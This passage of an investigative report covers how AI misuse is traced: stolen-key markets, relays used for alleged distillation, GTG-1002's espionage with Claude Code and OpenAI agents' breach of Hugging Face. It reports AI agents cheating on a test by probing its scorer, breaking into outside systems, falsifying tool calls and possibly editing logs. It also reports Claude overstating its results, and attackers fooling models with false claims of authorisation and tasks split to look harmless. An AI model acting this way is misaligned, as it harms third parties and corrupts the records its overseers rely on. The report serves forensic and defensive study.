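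The police could go further than Pillar by getting a court order for PayPal's records. PayPal has to send a seller's money somewhere, so the records might reveal a bank account and a name, though possibly someone else's. That seems a better lead than the greeting or the name servers.

### Prices and guarantees in late 2026

Silver.inc's discounts look modest compared with later ones. In September 2026 the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua relayed a Financial Times report on what Google's threat-intelligence group had found in underground markets. The same month, Kirk's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) described the resellers that he and his colleagues at the identity company Okta had been investigating. In November, Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) covered services including Jet Night, whose prices appear in Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud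 bills of up to $1 million* (2026).

| Seller or market | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Silver.inc, January 2026 | 40–60% off | Cohen and Fogel |
| Resellers, September 2026 | Sometimes 70–90% off | Kirk |
| Underground markets, September 2026 | Up to 97% off | Google, through the Financial Times and LB.ua |
| Jet Night, November 2026 | About $60 a month for unlimited use, against $100–250 | Google, through Help Net Security |

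The 97% discount is a maximum, which would reduce a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Average underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled during 2026, according to Google research reported by SecurityBrief US, but an account can double in price and still be very cheap. In Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*, Google's Jamie Collier said that criminals pay little for a private person's account but do pay for a company's.

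Some sellers guarantee access, LB.ua reported. If the AI company blocks an account, the seller replaces it for free. These replacements scatter the evidence an investigator needs. A customer who needs three replacements in a month leaves requests under four different names, perhaps at more than one provider, and the four account holders have no reason to know about each other. A seller can keep this promise only while he has accounts in stock. Jet Night, which may not offer a guarantee, announced several outages on Telegram, and Google thinks they probably happened because victims had discovered the break-ins and revoked their keys.

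A very low price may not mean that the access is stolen. Google argues that Jet Night could make a profit only with stolen keys, but Kirk's research suggests that sellers can also profit from free credits. A service called Poison Claude gathered $100 bonus credits from Amazon's cloud business and used them to sell access to Anthropic's models. Its operators left part of the system exposed, which let Kirk's team see that it had nearly 900 active users. Other sellers use bots to register fake accounts in bulk and pool the free credits. In such a scheme, no account holder has lost a key, and the name in the provider's log may not belong to a real person.

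Google found that an intruder had supplied Jet Night with stolen keys, so it didn't have to infer theft from the service's price. The intruder made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. Cohen and Fogel describe no such victim for silver.inc, so trial credits could still explain at least part of its discount.

Google also has better evidence that thieves and brokers are separate people. It calls the brokers "LLM Mixers". In one investigation it saw "two distinct operational" clusters, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. Infor.pl describes them as two groups that cooperated to take over and profit from a company's AI systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a thief who sells directly to other criminals.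 Google labels this thief UNC6780, and "UNC" means that it has not yet matched the cluster of activity to a known group.

Stolen credentials are sometimes available for free. In August 2026, someone released data from 5,871 infected computers on a Telegram channel. Kirk's team found dozens of valid API keys in the data, along with thousands of working session tokens, which let whoever holds them into an account without a password. A key released this way is as hard to trace to one taker as a key left in public code.

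### Whose address the next victim sees

During 2026 researchers also caught people connecting hijacked models to software for breaking into other computers, though the recorded cases are less conclusive than the headlines suggest. On 12 June Sysdig watched somebody use an open Ollama server to make the decisions for an automated hacking tool. The tool sent its full instructions with every request, so Sysdig's Michael Clark (2026) could describe it closely in *LLMjacking evolved*. Its targets were all on private practice networks, and Clark concedes that it might have a legitimate purpose, although taking the computing power was still illegal.

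Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* describes a more plainly criminal case, captured by Symantec's honeypot. The attackers wanted a model to find targets, steal data and install cryptocurrency-mining software, all without a human's approval. The decoy recorded the instructions but didn't carry them out. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes a case from March in which somebody aimed a hijacked model at a third party's live website. In the instructions, they claimed full authorisation for a security test. That may have been true, but Clark found similar wording in the tool he studied and thinks it was there to keep the model cooperative. None of these three cases includes a confirmed break-in at an outside victim.

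If one of them had succeeded, the victim would probably not have seen the address of the hijacked model server. A language model returns text to the attacker's program. When that text calls for a page from the target, the program requests it, so the target sees the address of the machine running the program, or of a proxy in front of it.

Using a hijacked model hides the attacker mainly from the AI company, which has no account of his to ban, and does little to hide him from the victim. The owner of the model server may have better evidence than the victim, because the server receives the attacker's instructions, which can name the target, and the IP address they came from. But as Clark points out, someone who leaves a model server open to the internet is probably not watching it. In Sysdig's case, the requests came from four residential IP addresses in India, and Clark attributed them to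 one actor because the tool and its practice targets were the same. A home connection is a good lead for the police.

If the attacker rents access from a broker, an investigator would need logs from the target, the provider and probably the broker to connect the attack to the instructions.

When an attacker runs the program inside a company he has already broken into, the next victim sees that innocent company's address. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker, who Google suspects was financially motivated, getting into an organisation's cloud system and assembling a set of AI agents there. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. Their traffic left from the organisation's own addresses, so the organisation would have looked like the attacker to the next victims, although it was in the same position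 as computer C in Clark and Landau's example.

Intruders can also install their own model on systems they have breached. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* reports that Google suspects UNC6508, a spying group with links to China, of installing a freely downloadable model inside cloud systems it had breached. As with stolen weights, no provider then has a log of the prompts, and if the intruders delete their files before they leave, there may be no record of the prompts at all.

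## Relay services and the US accusations of distillation against Chinese AI companies

A relay service resells access to AI models by passing its customers' requests through a pool of accounts. Silver.inc did much the same with hijacked access, but a relay can pay for its accounts instead of stealing them. American AI companies and the US government say that Chinese AI companies have used relays to copy American models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The providers have logs of the requests, but it is hard to show who originally sent them.

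### How a relay passes on a request

Customers of a relay pay it instead of the model's provider, and send it their prompt along with the name of the model they want. Encryption protects the prompt only as far as the relay, which decrypts it and forwards it over a second connection (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, *What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026). The relay can therefore read the prompt, change it, and choose which account to use and even which model answers.

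Setting up a relay takes little skill. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers, which it calls "shadow APIs". Eleven ran on open-source software, mainly OneAPI and its offshoot NewAPI, that manages a stock of API keys, routes requests among them and retries automatically after a failure. Fifteen were individuals who gave no verifiable identity, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the paper was written.

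On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI described larger operations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies call relays "transfer stations". According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the operators automatically strip out identifying data and use central software that chooses a route for each request, partly by price. A route may lead through the provider's own API, a cloud company that offers the same model, or another reseller. If a provider blocks one route, the software switches to another, so a single customer's work may be spread across many accounts at several companies.

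How much an investigator can learn from the name on an account depends on how the relay got the account. The name on a stolen account is the victim's, while a falsely registered account may not lead to any real person. A bought account may be in the name of a real employee, and the only thing wrong with it may be who uses it, such as people in a country where the provider doesn't sell, or a whole team sharing one person's subscription. A subscriber who rents out his login also leaves a real name, and he may be able to tell an investigator who paid him.

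The American accusations mostly concern false registrations and shared subscriptions. The agencies say that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, and SecureWorld reports that they singled out StepFun for using pools of employees' accounts. Anthropic calls the accounts it found "fraudulent" and says that people most often set up such accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups. It doesn't mention stolen credentials. Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown by type, and SecureWorld reports none from the advisory, so the proportion of stolen accounts is unknown. If it is zero, these chains would include a broker and a downstream user but no one who stole credentials.

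### The February accusations

In a letter of 12 February 2026 to the House of Representatives' committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American research and said that Chinese companies relied on "networks of unauthorised resellers" to evade its controls, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The quoted passages don't include the number of accounts involved, the names of the resellers that supplied them, or how OpenAI linked them to DeepSeek. OpenAI also told the House that most of the hostile activity came from China, with occasional traces from Russia, according to Caixin Global's AI-generated summary of its own article (2026).

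Anthropic gave more detail on 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. It attributed each campaign to a company "with high confidence".

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Stated basis for naming the company |
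|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, "censorship-safe" replies | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing checked against its public product plans |

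The totals average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could make alone, so many of the accounts may have looked ordinary individually. The three companies' shares are very unequal. DeepSeek, the best known, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges.

Anthropic published these totals, a general description of its methods, and one sample prompt, which it says only approximates the real ones. It did not publish network addresses, account records or metadata, and it did not name the other companies that it says confirmed some of its findings. Outsiders can compare the campaign's timing with MiniMax's product releases, but they can verify almost nothing else.

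It is also unclear who registered the accounts. Anthropic writes that the labs generated the exchanges "through" the fraudulent accounts, but later explains that labs buy access from commercial proxy services, or relays, which run their own networks of such accounts. If these labs did so, relay staff may have registered most of the accounts, and the labs may only have been customers. Anthropic names the labs it accuses but does not name any relays.

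### From a crowd of accounts to one company

To name a company, Anthropic had to work out which accounts belonged together and then who was using them. A relay makes the second step harder because the signs that link accounts often point to the relay.

Anthropic found identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing among DeepSeek's accounts. It took these as signs of "load balancing", or spreading work over many accounts so that none reaches its limit. But relays do this for all their customers, and a relay that buys accounts in bulk may well pay for them with the same few cards. Anthropic itself describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

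The agencies' advice on detection has the same limitation. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, providers should look for accounts that run day and night without idle periods, new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost at once, and sudden changes in identifying data. These are good ways to distinguish automated or shared use from one person at a keyboard, but a relay with customers in several time zones and an honest company that has automated its work can both run without idle periods.

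Prompt content is more useful for finding the user, since it normally comes from the customer. A single request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst, as in Anthropic's sample prompt, is harmless. When variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, somebody is probably collecting training data. Content can also narrow down who that is. DeepSeek's accounts were allegedly used to ask Claude for "censorship-safe" ways to handle questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train a model to avoid those subjects. That would suit a developer in China, which could be one of DeepSeek's domestic competitors as easily as DeepSeek itself.

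The evidence against MiniMax is more specific. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. A relay's traffic might also shift, since many customers try a new model on its first day, but it would not consist of the same narrow set of prompts. In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI add that MiniMax used planted instructions (prompt injection) to try to convince Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, that it was a MiniMax product. Unless somebody wanted to frame MiniMax, whoever wrote the instructions was probably working on a MiniMax product.

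Anthropic relied on request metadata for all three companies. This is information that accompanies a prompt, such as a network address, an account identifier or the software version. Anthropic doesn't say which metadata led it to individual researchers. If relays strip out identifying data, as the agencies say they do, a match depends on someone making a mistake or on accounts that didn't go through a relay. A match with an employee also doesn't prove a company campaign, because people who work at DeepSeek may use Claude for their own projects. To attribute the activity to the company, Anthropic would also need to consider the volume and purpose of the prompts.

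Anthropic says that in some cases other companies saw "the same actors and behaviors" on their own platforms. If another provider had identified DeepSeek from its own records, that would strongly support the attribution. But Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other labs. If a partner had only searched for addresses that Anthropic sent it, a match would show that the same machines were active on both platforms, but not who ran them.

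### Six companies and one government

The US government then joined the companies in making these accusations. In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported a warning from Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director. In June, according to Caixin Global, Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

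The September advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted "billions of tokens" (a token is a short piece of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their strategy for developing AI. For each company, the agencies listed the models it had copied from and the skills it was after. They gave no account numbers or sample prompts and didn't explain how they had connected the traffic to the company, even in the long entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

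Some of the details look careless. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and that it released R1 in early 2025. But their list of those models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek issued under the same names, but GPT-5 would still fall outside their dates. The agencies' list for Moonshot AI includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so Moonshot could have run it without an account or a relay. These errors don't clear either company, but they are a reason not to rely on the lists for who copied what and when.

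It is also unclear how much the advisory relies on the companies' own claims. Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic championed the investigation. SecureWorld's summary of the advisory includes MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which Anthropic had described in February, and says that the agencies cited industry disclosures about proxy networks. The NSA may well have its own intelligence that it can't publish, but readers can't tell which statements are based on it, so they can't treat the advisory as independent confirmation of everything Anthropic had already said.

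The agencies state the companies' role as fact, but say only that it was "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" for a probability of roughly 55 to 80%. If the agencies followed that convention, they left considerable room for doubt. "Awareness" also doesn't mean that the government ordered the campaigns, paid for them or received the results. Chinese officials could have learned of the accusations from the news once OpenAI and Anthropic had made them public, although the agencies presumably mean more than that.

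SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction, and that even state awareness is an inference. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* goes further than the agencies' wording by describing the practice as "tacitly encouraged" by leaders in Beijing. The relays are weak evidence of official approval because, according to SecureWorld's summary, they bypass Chinese access controls as well as American ones.

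### The replies, and whether distillation is theft

SecureWorld, Help Net Security and CyberScoop's reports on the advisory quote no reply from the six companies or the Chinese government, and Caixin Global's summary mentions none. This coverage therefore lacks the Chinese side of the case, including any innocent explanation for the accounts, such as staff using Claude to write ordinary code.

A Chinese specialist in intellectual-property compliance told Caixin that the American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. In July Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. They argued that distillation is an essential technique, and that policymakers should deal with unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial rules. So Microsoft,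 which had sued Storm-2139 over stolen keys, was also asking the government not to treat distillation itself as the offence.

Breaking a provider's terms of use is not obviously theft. The weights never left the provider's computers, and if the user bought a subscription, the provider got paid. Computer Weekly adds that the accusers had also taken other people's work. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their conduct differed from the Chinese companies', and none had replied by the time it published.

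The agencies and Anthropic both accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to these companies' use of false accounts, evasion of regional limits, and enormous numbers of prompts aimed at the features that were most expensive to develop. Google went further and called this kind of extraction a form of intellectual property theft. Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as weapons development. That may be a good reason to stop the practice, but it doesn't affect whether the practice is theft. False registration is the strongest part of the complaint because deceiving the provider is more serious than sharing a subscription, which makes the missing breakdown of the 24,000 accounts more important.

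### What the relay's customer receives

A customer who pays a relay for GPT-5 may get a different model. *KBF* (2026) notes that a relay can save money by sending requests to a cheaper model while charging for the expensive one.

Zhang and colleagues found their 17 resellers by looking through the code that researchers publish with their papers. They started with two major AI conferences in 2024, where 21 of the 92 projects that called a commercial model used an unofficial reseller. They then searched for those resellers' addresses in other public code, and counted 187 papers that had relied on one. Finally, they bought access from three of the resellers and tested eight models at each with LLMmap, a program that sends a model fixed questions and finds the closest match in a library of known models.

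Of the 24 combinations, 11 failed. At two of the resellers, the model sold as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download. When Zhang and colleagues tried LLMmap on models whose identity they knew, it wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 tests would produce about one false alarm, so chance can't account for all 11 failures. In four of the 11, however, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same company, which a dishonest reseller would have little reason to supply. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports an identification but doesn't prove it.

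In the worst result, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% on a set of medical exam questions through the official service but about 37% through all three resellers, even though LLMmap identified the model correctly each time. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause of the drop, but altered settings or instructions might explain it. The three resellers may have shared a supplier, since their scores were nearly identical.

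Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They chose questions that the official model answers correctly and cheaper models tend to miss, then compared each relay's score with the official model's.

| | Cheaper than the official service | Same price or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Relays tested | 10 | 10 |
| Relays whose answers differed from the official model's | 7 | 2 |

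If price made no difference, a gap this large would still turn up about 7% of the time. Wu and colleagues did not choose the relays at random, and they left out any that took only cryptocurrency or had no English interface, so the sample may contain few of the transfer stations that the agencies describe. They retested 35 of the 36 relay-model combinations 11 to 18 days later, and seven had gained or lost a flag. One possible reason is what *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) calls mixed routing, in which a relay sends some requests to the advertised model and others to a substitute, so a single test can easily miss the substitution.

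Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. Wu and colleagues couldn't tell whether these relays were adding hidden text or miscounting. If they add text, requests from unrelated customers would reach the provider with the same long passage attached. An analyst who grouped accounts with similar prompts could then mistake a relay's customers for a single user.

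This substitution doesn't undermine Anthropic's count of exchanges, because Anthropic counted requests that reached Claude, but it does affect evidence from the customer's side. If the police find a fraudster's computer set up to use "GPT-5" through a relay, OpenAI may have no record of him, because the relay may have sent his prompts to GLM. A Chinese lab with a file of "Claude answers" would have ordered answers from Claude but may have received another model's. A lab is harder to cheat than a student, since the agencies say that these companies check the quality of the answers. Substitution also makes it harder to argue, from the similarity of their answers, that a lab's model was copied from a particular other model.

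The provider may also be responsible for a poor answer. Help Net Security reports that the agencies advise providers to send suspected distillers to weaker models without telling them. If a provider does this to a relay's accounts, every customer of that relay gets the weaker model, including those not involved in distillation. An outside auditor would then have trouble telling whether the relay or the provider had switched models.

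## Attacks traced through a model provider's own records

When somebody uses a hosted model to break into a company, the company has traces of the intruder's commands and the addresses they came from, while the model's provider has the conversation that produced those commands.

Much of that conversation consists of tool calls. A model working as an agent sends a command, such as a network scan, to a program on the user's side, which runs it and returns the result so that the model can choose the next step. The command and the result both pass through the provider's servers, so the provider can see the user's original instructions, the user's other targets and sometimes the stolen data itself. It also has account details, payment records, and the time and network address of each session. The victim has none of this information, but only the victim can confirm that a command worked.

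### How long the records last, and who can demand them

Retention periods vary by provider. Microsoft usually keeps Azure prompts for up to thirty days, while other providers offer "zero data retention", meaning they don't keep prompts and answers after replying. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Such monitoring can flag misuse as it happens, but it is less useful to an investigation three months later unless the system keeps a copy of what it flagged.

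In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets investigators use a subpoena to get a subscriber's name, network addresses, session times and means of payment. They generally need a judge's warrant for the content of messages. They can also order a company to preserve its existing records for 90 days while they obtain the subpoena or warrant. Congress passed the Act in 1986 with email and remote storage in mind, so lawyers can argue about how it applies to prompts. A private plaintiff can seek account records through discovery, as in the Storm-2139 case, but a victim with no lawsuit or police case can only ask the company for them. Foreign police often have to request records through their own government and the American one, which can easily take longer than 30 days.

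### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, its programming agent. It spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

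The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. A victim would have seen the scans and the break-in, but not the cover story or the list of other targets.

Anthropic could also estimate that the model did 80–90% of the work, based on the pace and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several per second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. A victim might have guessed from the speed that software was doing the work, but could hardly have known when a person stepped in.

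Claude often exaggerated its results in these records. It reported stolen passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so an investigator who counted its reported successes without checking them would have counted too many.

The public evidence for naming China is much thinner. The full report states as fact that the group is state-sponsored, while SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) gives the company's confidence as "high". The report doesn't explain the basis for this judgement. It lists no network addresses, malware samples or account details that another security company could look for in its own data, and security researchers complained about this when it came out. When Anthropic accused companies of distillation three months later, it at least said what kind of evidence pointed to each one.

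The choice of targets would suit a government, but criminals also steal from technology companies and banks. Anthropic may have had good reasons for not publishing more, such as protecting its methods or a police inquiry. Its closest answer to critics in the report is its statement that it notified the authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate. Some recipients could presumably check part of the account against their own logs, but readers can't tell whether any did, or whether they agreed with the attribution to China.

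Anthropic doesn't say whether the group stole the accounts it used, rented them from a relay or opened them under false names. If a broker supplied them, nobody has publicly identified that broker.

The other missing link is between the group and whoever may have received its access. Anthropic saw evidence that the group had handed lasting access to some victims' networks to "additional teams", but it could see only what people did with Claude. A team that took over without using Claude would have left nothing in Anthropic's records. As with ToyMaker and Cactus, the best place to look for a handover would be the victims' own networks.

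### Tracing the intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an intruder had got into part of the company's production systems. The company had used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials involved. It found that the intruder was a system of AI agents but could not tell which model they ran on, or even whether it was a commercial model that somebody had tricked or one that anyone can download. It had no suspect when it reported the attack to the police. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) noted that the company had still not publicly attributed the attack.

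OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a worried customer asking whether the intruder had taken any of its data. OpenAI's systems already held records of the attack, but nobody there had connected them with the news.

Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network, where the company was testing its models' hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, nothing about the alert suggested a link to Hugging Face. Staff traced the activity to an account at an outside storage company, where the agents had been storing files. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face.

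Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. It also reported finding the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

The matching credentials were not conclusive on their own. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where other people could have found them too, and had entered the storage account with a credential that was already public. The server name was stronger evidence, but an outsider who had broken into OpenAI could also have attacked from there. OpenAI could rule this out because it had the agents' transcripts. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

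Hugging Face's evidence contained OpenAI's name, though it is unclear when anybody noticed. Even if somebody had noticed before 16 July, Hugging Face would have been rash to accuse OpenAI because of a server name. The names on the credentials would not have helped either, since they belonged to Hugging Face users who had nothing to do with the attack. The match was partly luck, because OpenAI began its search after an alert about something else.

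After the identification, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had acted without malice.

### Checking the provider's account

This attribution is more credible than most because OpenAI had little reason to accuse itself falsely. But a company that admits to an incident may still want to play down its extent, and outsiders depend on the company's records to judge how far it went.

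METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its technical report. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI-safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

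The transcripts changed the account of the agents' motive. In a later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to cheat on OpenAI's test and expected to find its reference solutions at Hugging Face. OpenAI had said much the same in July. METR agreed that the agents were cheating but concluded that they seemed to be looking more for information on how the test's automatic scorer worked than for the answers.

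Checking the claims in OpenAI's report was outside the agreed scope of METR's review, and METR did not see the report in advance. OpenAI set the dates the review covered and could remove non-public information. The reviewers had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request data. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the review's conclusions.

At first OpenAI gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, it added an overlapping set of 1,196. To test how complete the collection was, METR took 100 random messages from the agents' message store and looked for the transcript where each was sent. It concluded that agents in the collection had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. Reviewers of other providers could copy this test, which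 takes little work, but it can't detect agents that never used the message store.

The records were not entirely reliable. Over 7% of the transcripts included tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, though these were all small experiments and easy to spot. By 19 July the agents had gained enough control of the system to make editing the message store feasible, and OpenAI did not copy it until the 20th. METR thinks significant tampering was unlikely but couldn't rule it out. Three people could not read everything in six days, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack, and found that it made mistakes.

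Hugging Face reported that it had cut off the intruder on 13 July, and the transcripts show the agents losing access at that time, so this check didn't rely on OpenAI's statements alone. Outsiders had no such pair of records to compare for GTG-1002.

A provider can also miss things in its own files without hiding anything. In July Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its security tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had got into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. These contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A provider counting the stolen keys in a broker's pool has the same problem, because its total includes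 only the keys it knew how to look for.

METR wants future investigators to have broad access, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved, according to The Decoder. To investigate stolen access, they would also need account and payment records. Providers may be more reluctant to share these records because they concern customers rather than the company's own tests.

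### The reports about Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding security flaws for general release. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a few outsiders were using it. According to Fortune (2026), they met in a private Discord channel and gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model, partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that they guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's naming habits, which they had learned from data stolen from the recruitment company Mercor.

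Anthropic's statement did not confirm that outsiders had used the model. In CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, a spokesperson said the company was looking into a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems and had found no breach beyond them. Bloomberg's evidence was screenshots and a live demonstration, The Next Web reports. A live demonstration is hard to fake, but it proves only that somebody had working access, not how they got it. The story is probably true but unconfirmed.

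If the report is true, some of the people using the contractor's access were not entitled to it, and Anthropic's log might show only the contractor. The group reportedly kept to harmless jobs, such as building simple websites, to avoid attention. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 because its sustained attacks stood out. A provider would have no reason to investigate a request for a website unless it noticed something else, such as logins from two cities at once.

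The contractor's role is also unclear. He may have lent out a login, used it on the group's behalf or shown the others a way in. Tom's Hardware says he let in "colleagues", which doesn't quite match a Discord group of enthusiasts.

### Stolen accounts, relays and private hardware

The provider's evidence weakens in different ways depending on how the user reached the model.

| | Stolen credential | Relay | Model on private hardware |
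|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tool calls | Mixed with the account holder's own | Mixed with other customers', and perhaps altered | No provider has them |
| Name and payment details | The account holder's | Those of the relay's accounts | None |
| Network address | The user's, or that of a proxy | The relay's | None |

When a credential has been stolen, the provider first has to separate the intruder's requests from the account holder's. Request times, IP addresses and sudden changes of subject help, but someone may still have to read much of the victim's confidential work. The victim's privacy settings also apply to the intruder's requests. If the accounting firm had switched off prompt storage, the provider would have no stored copy of the fraudster's prompts either.

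A relay that splits requests among several providers can make misuse even harder to detect. Anthropic recognised GTG-1002 from a sustained pattern of requests. If a relay had sent a third of them to Claude and the rest elsewhere, each provider would have seen only some of the many small technical tasks, which the group had designed to look innocent.

A copy of the records sometimes survives on the attacker's side. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* reports that researchers at OpenAnalysis recovered logs of an attacker using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and that the material described break-ins at 14 or more companies. VPNCentral is not a strong source, but if genuine, such logs would be valuable because they would show work done with two providers in one place, and outsiders could read them without either provider's permission.

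When the model runs on private hardware, files like these may be the only record of the prompts. If the intruder at Hugging Face had used a downloaded model on its own machines, no provider could have matched the credentials on 20 July. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own computers, so none of the attack data left them. An attacker who ran the model this way would also keep their data private.

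## Three leaked models: NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

NovelAI's image generator, Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model known as Miqu all leaked between October 2022 and January 2024. Their developers had meant to restrict access, but after the leaks anyone could download the models and run them on private hardware. An intruder took NovelAI's model, somebody with research access probably leaked LLaMA, and Mistral blamed the Miqu leak on a customer's employee. No published account names the person who first leaked the weights in any of the three cases.

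### NovelAI, October 2022

NovelAI is a subscription service that started with AI-written stories. On 3 October 2022 its developer, Anlatan, added an image generator. Anlatan had made it by training Stable Diffusion, a freely available model, on a large collection of anime-style pictures. Three days after the launch, the model and its training code were circulating online.

Accounts of the break-in differ. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, write that hackers attacked NovelAI's server. Analytics India Magazine reported that a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, had extracted the model with "an exploit on GitHub". These accounts may both be right, because the intruder could have used credentials found on GitHub to reach the servers that held the weights. Genius Society's *NovelAI Mirror*, a page that redistributes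 the files, reproduces the note that came with them, which lists code from NovelAI's private GitHub repositories separately from the model files and says that the leaker had removed the credentials from that code. Anlatan would know whether those credentials gave access to the servers, but the public evidence allows only a guess.

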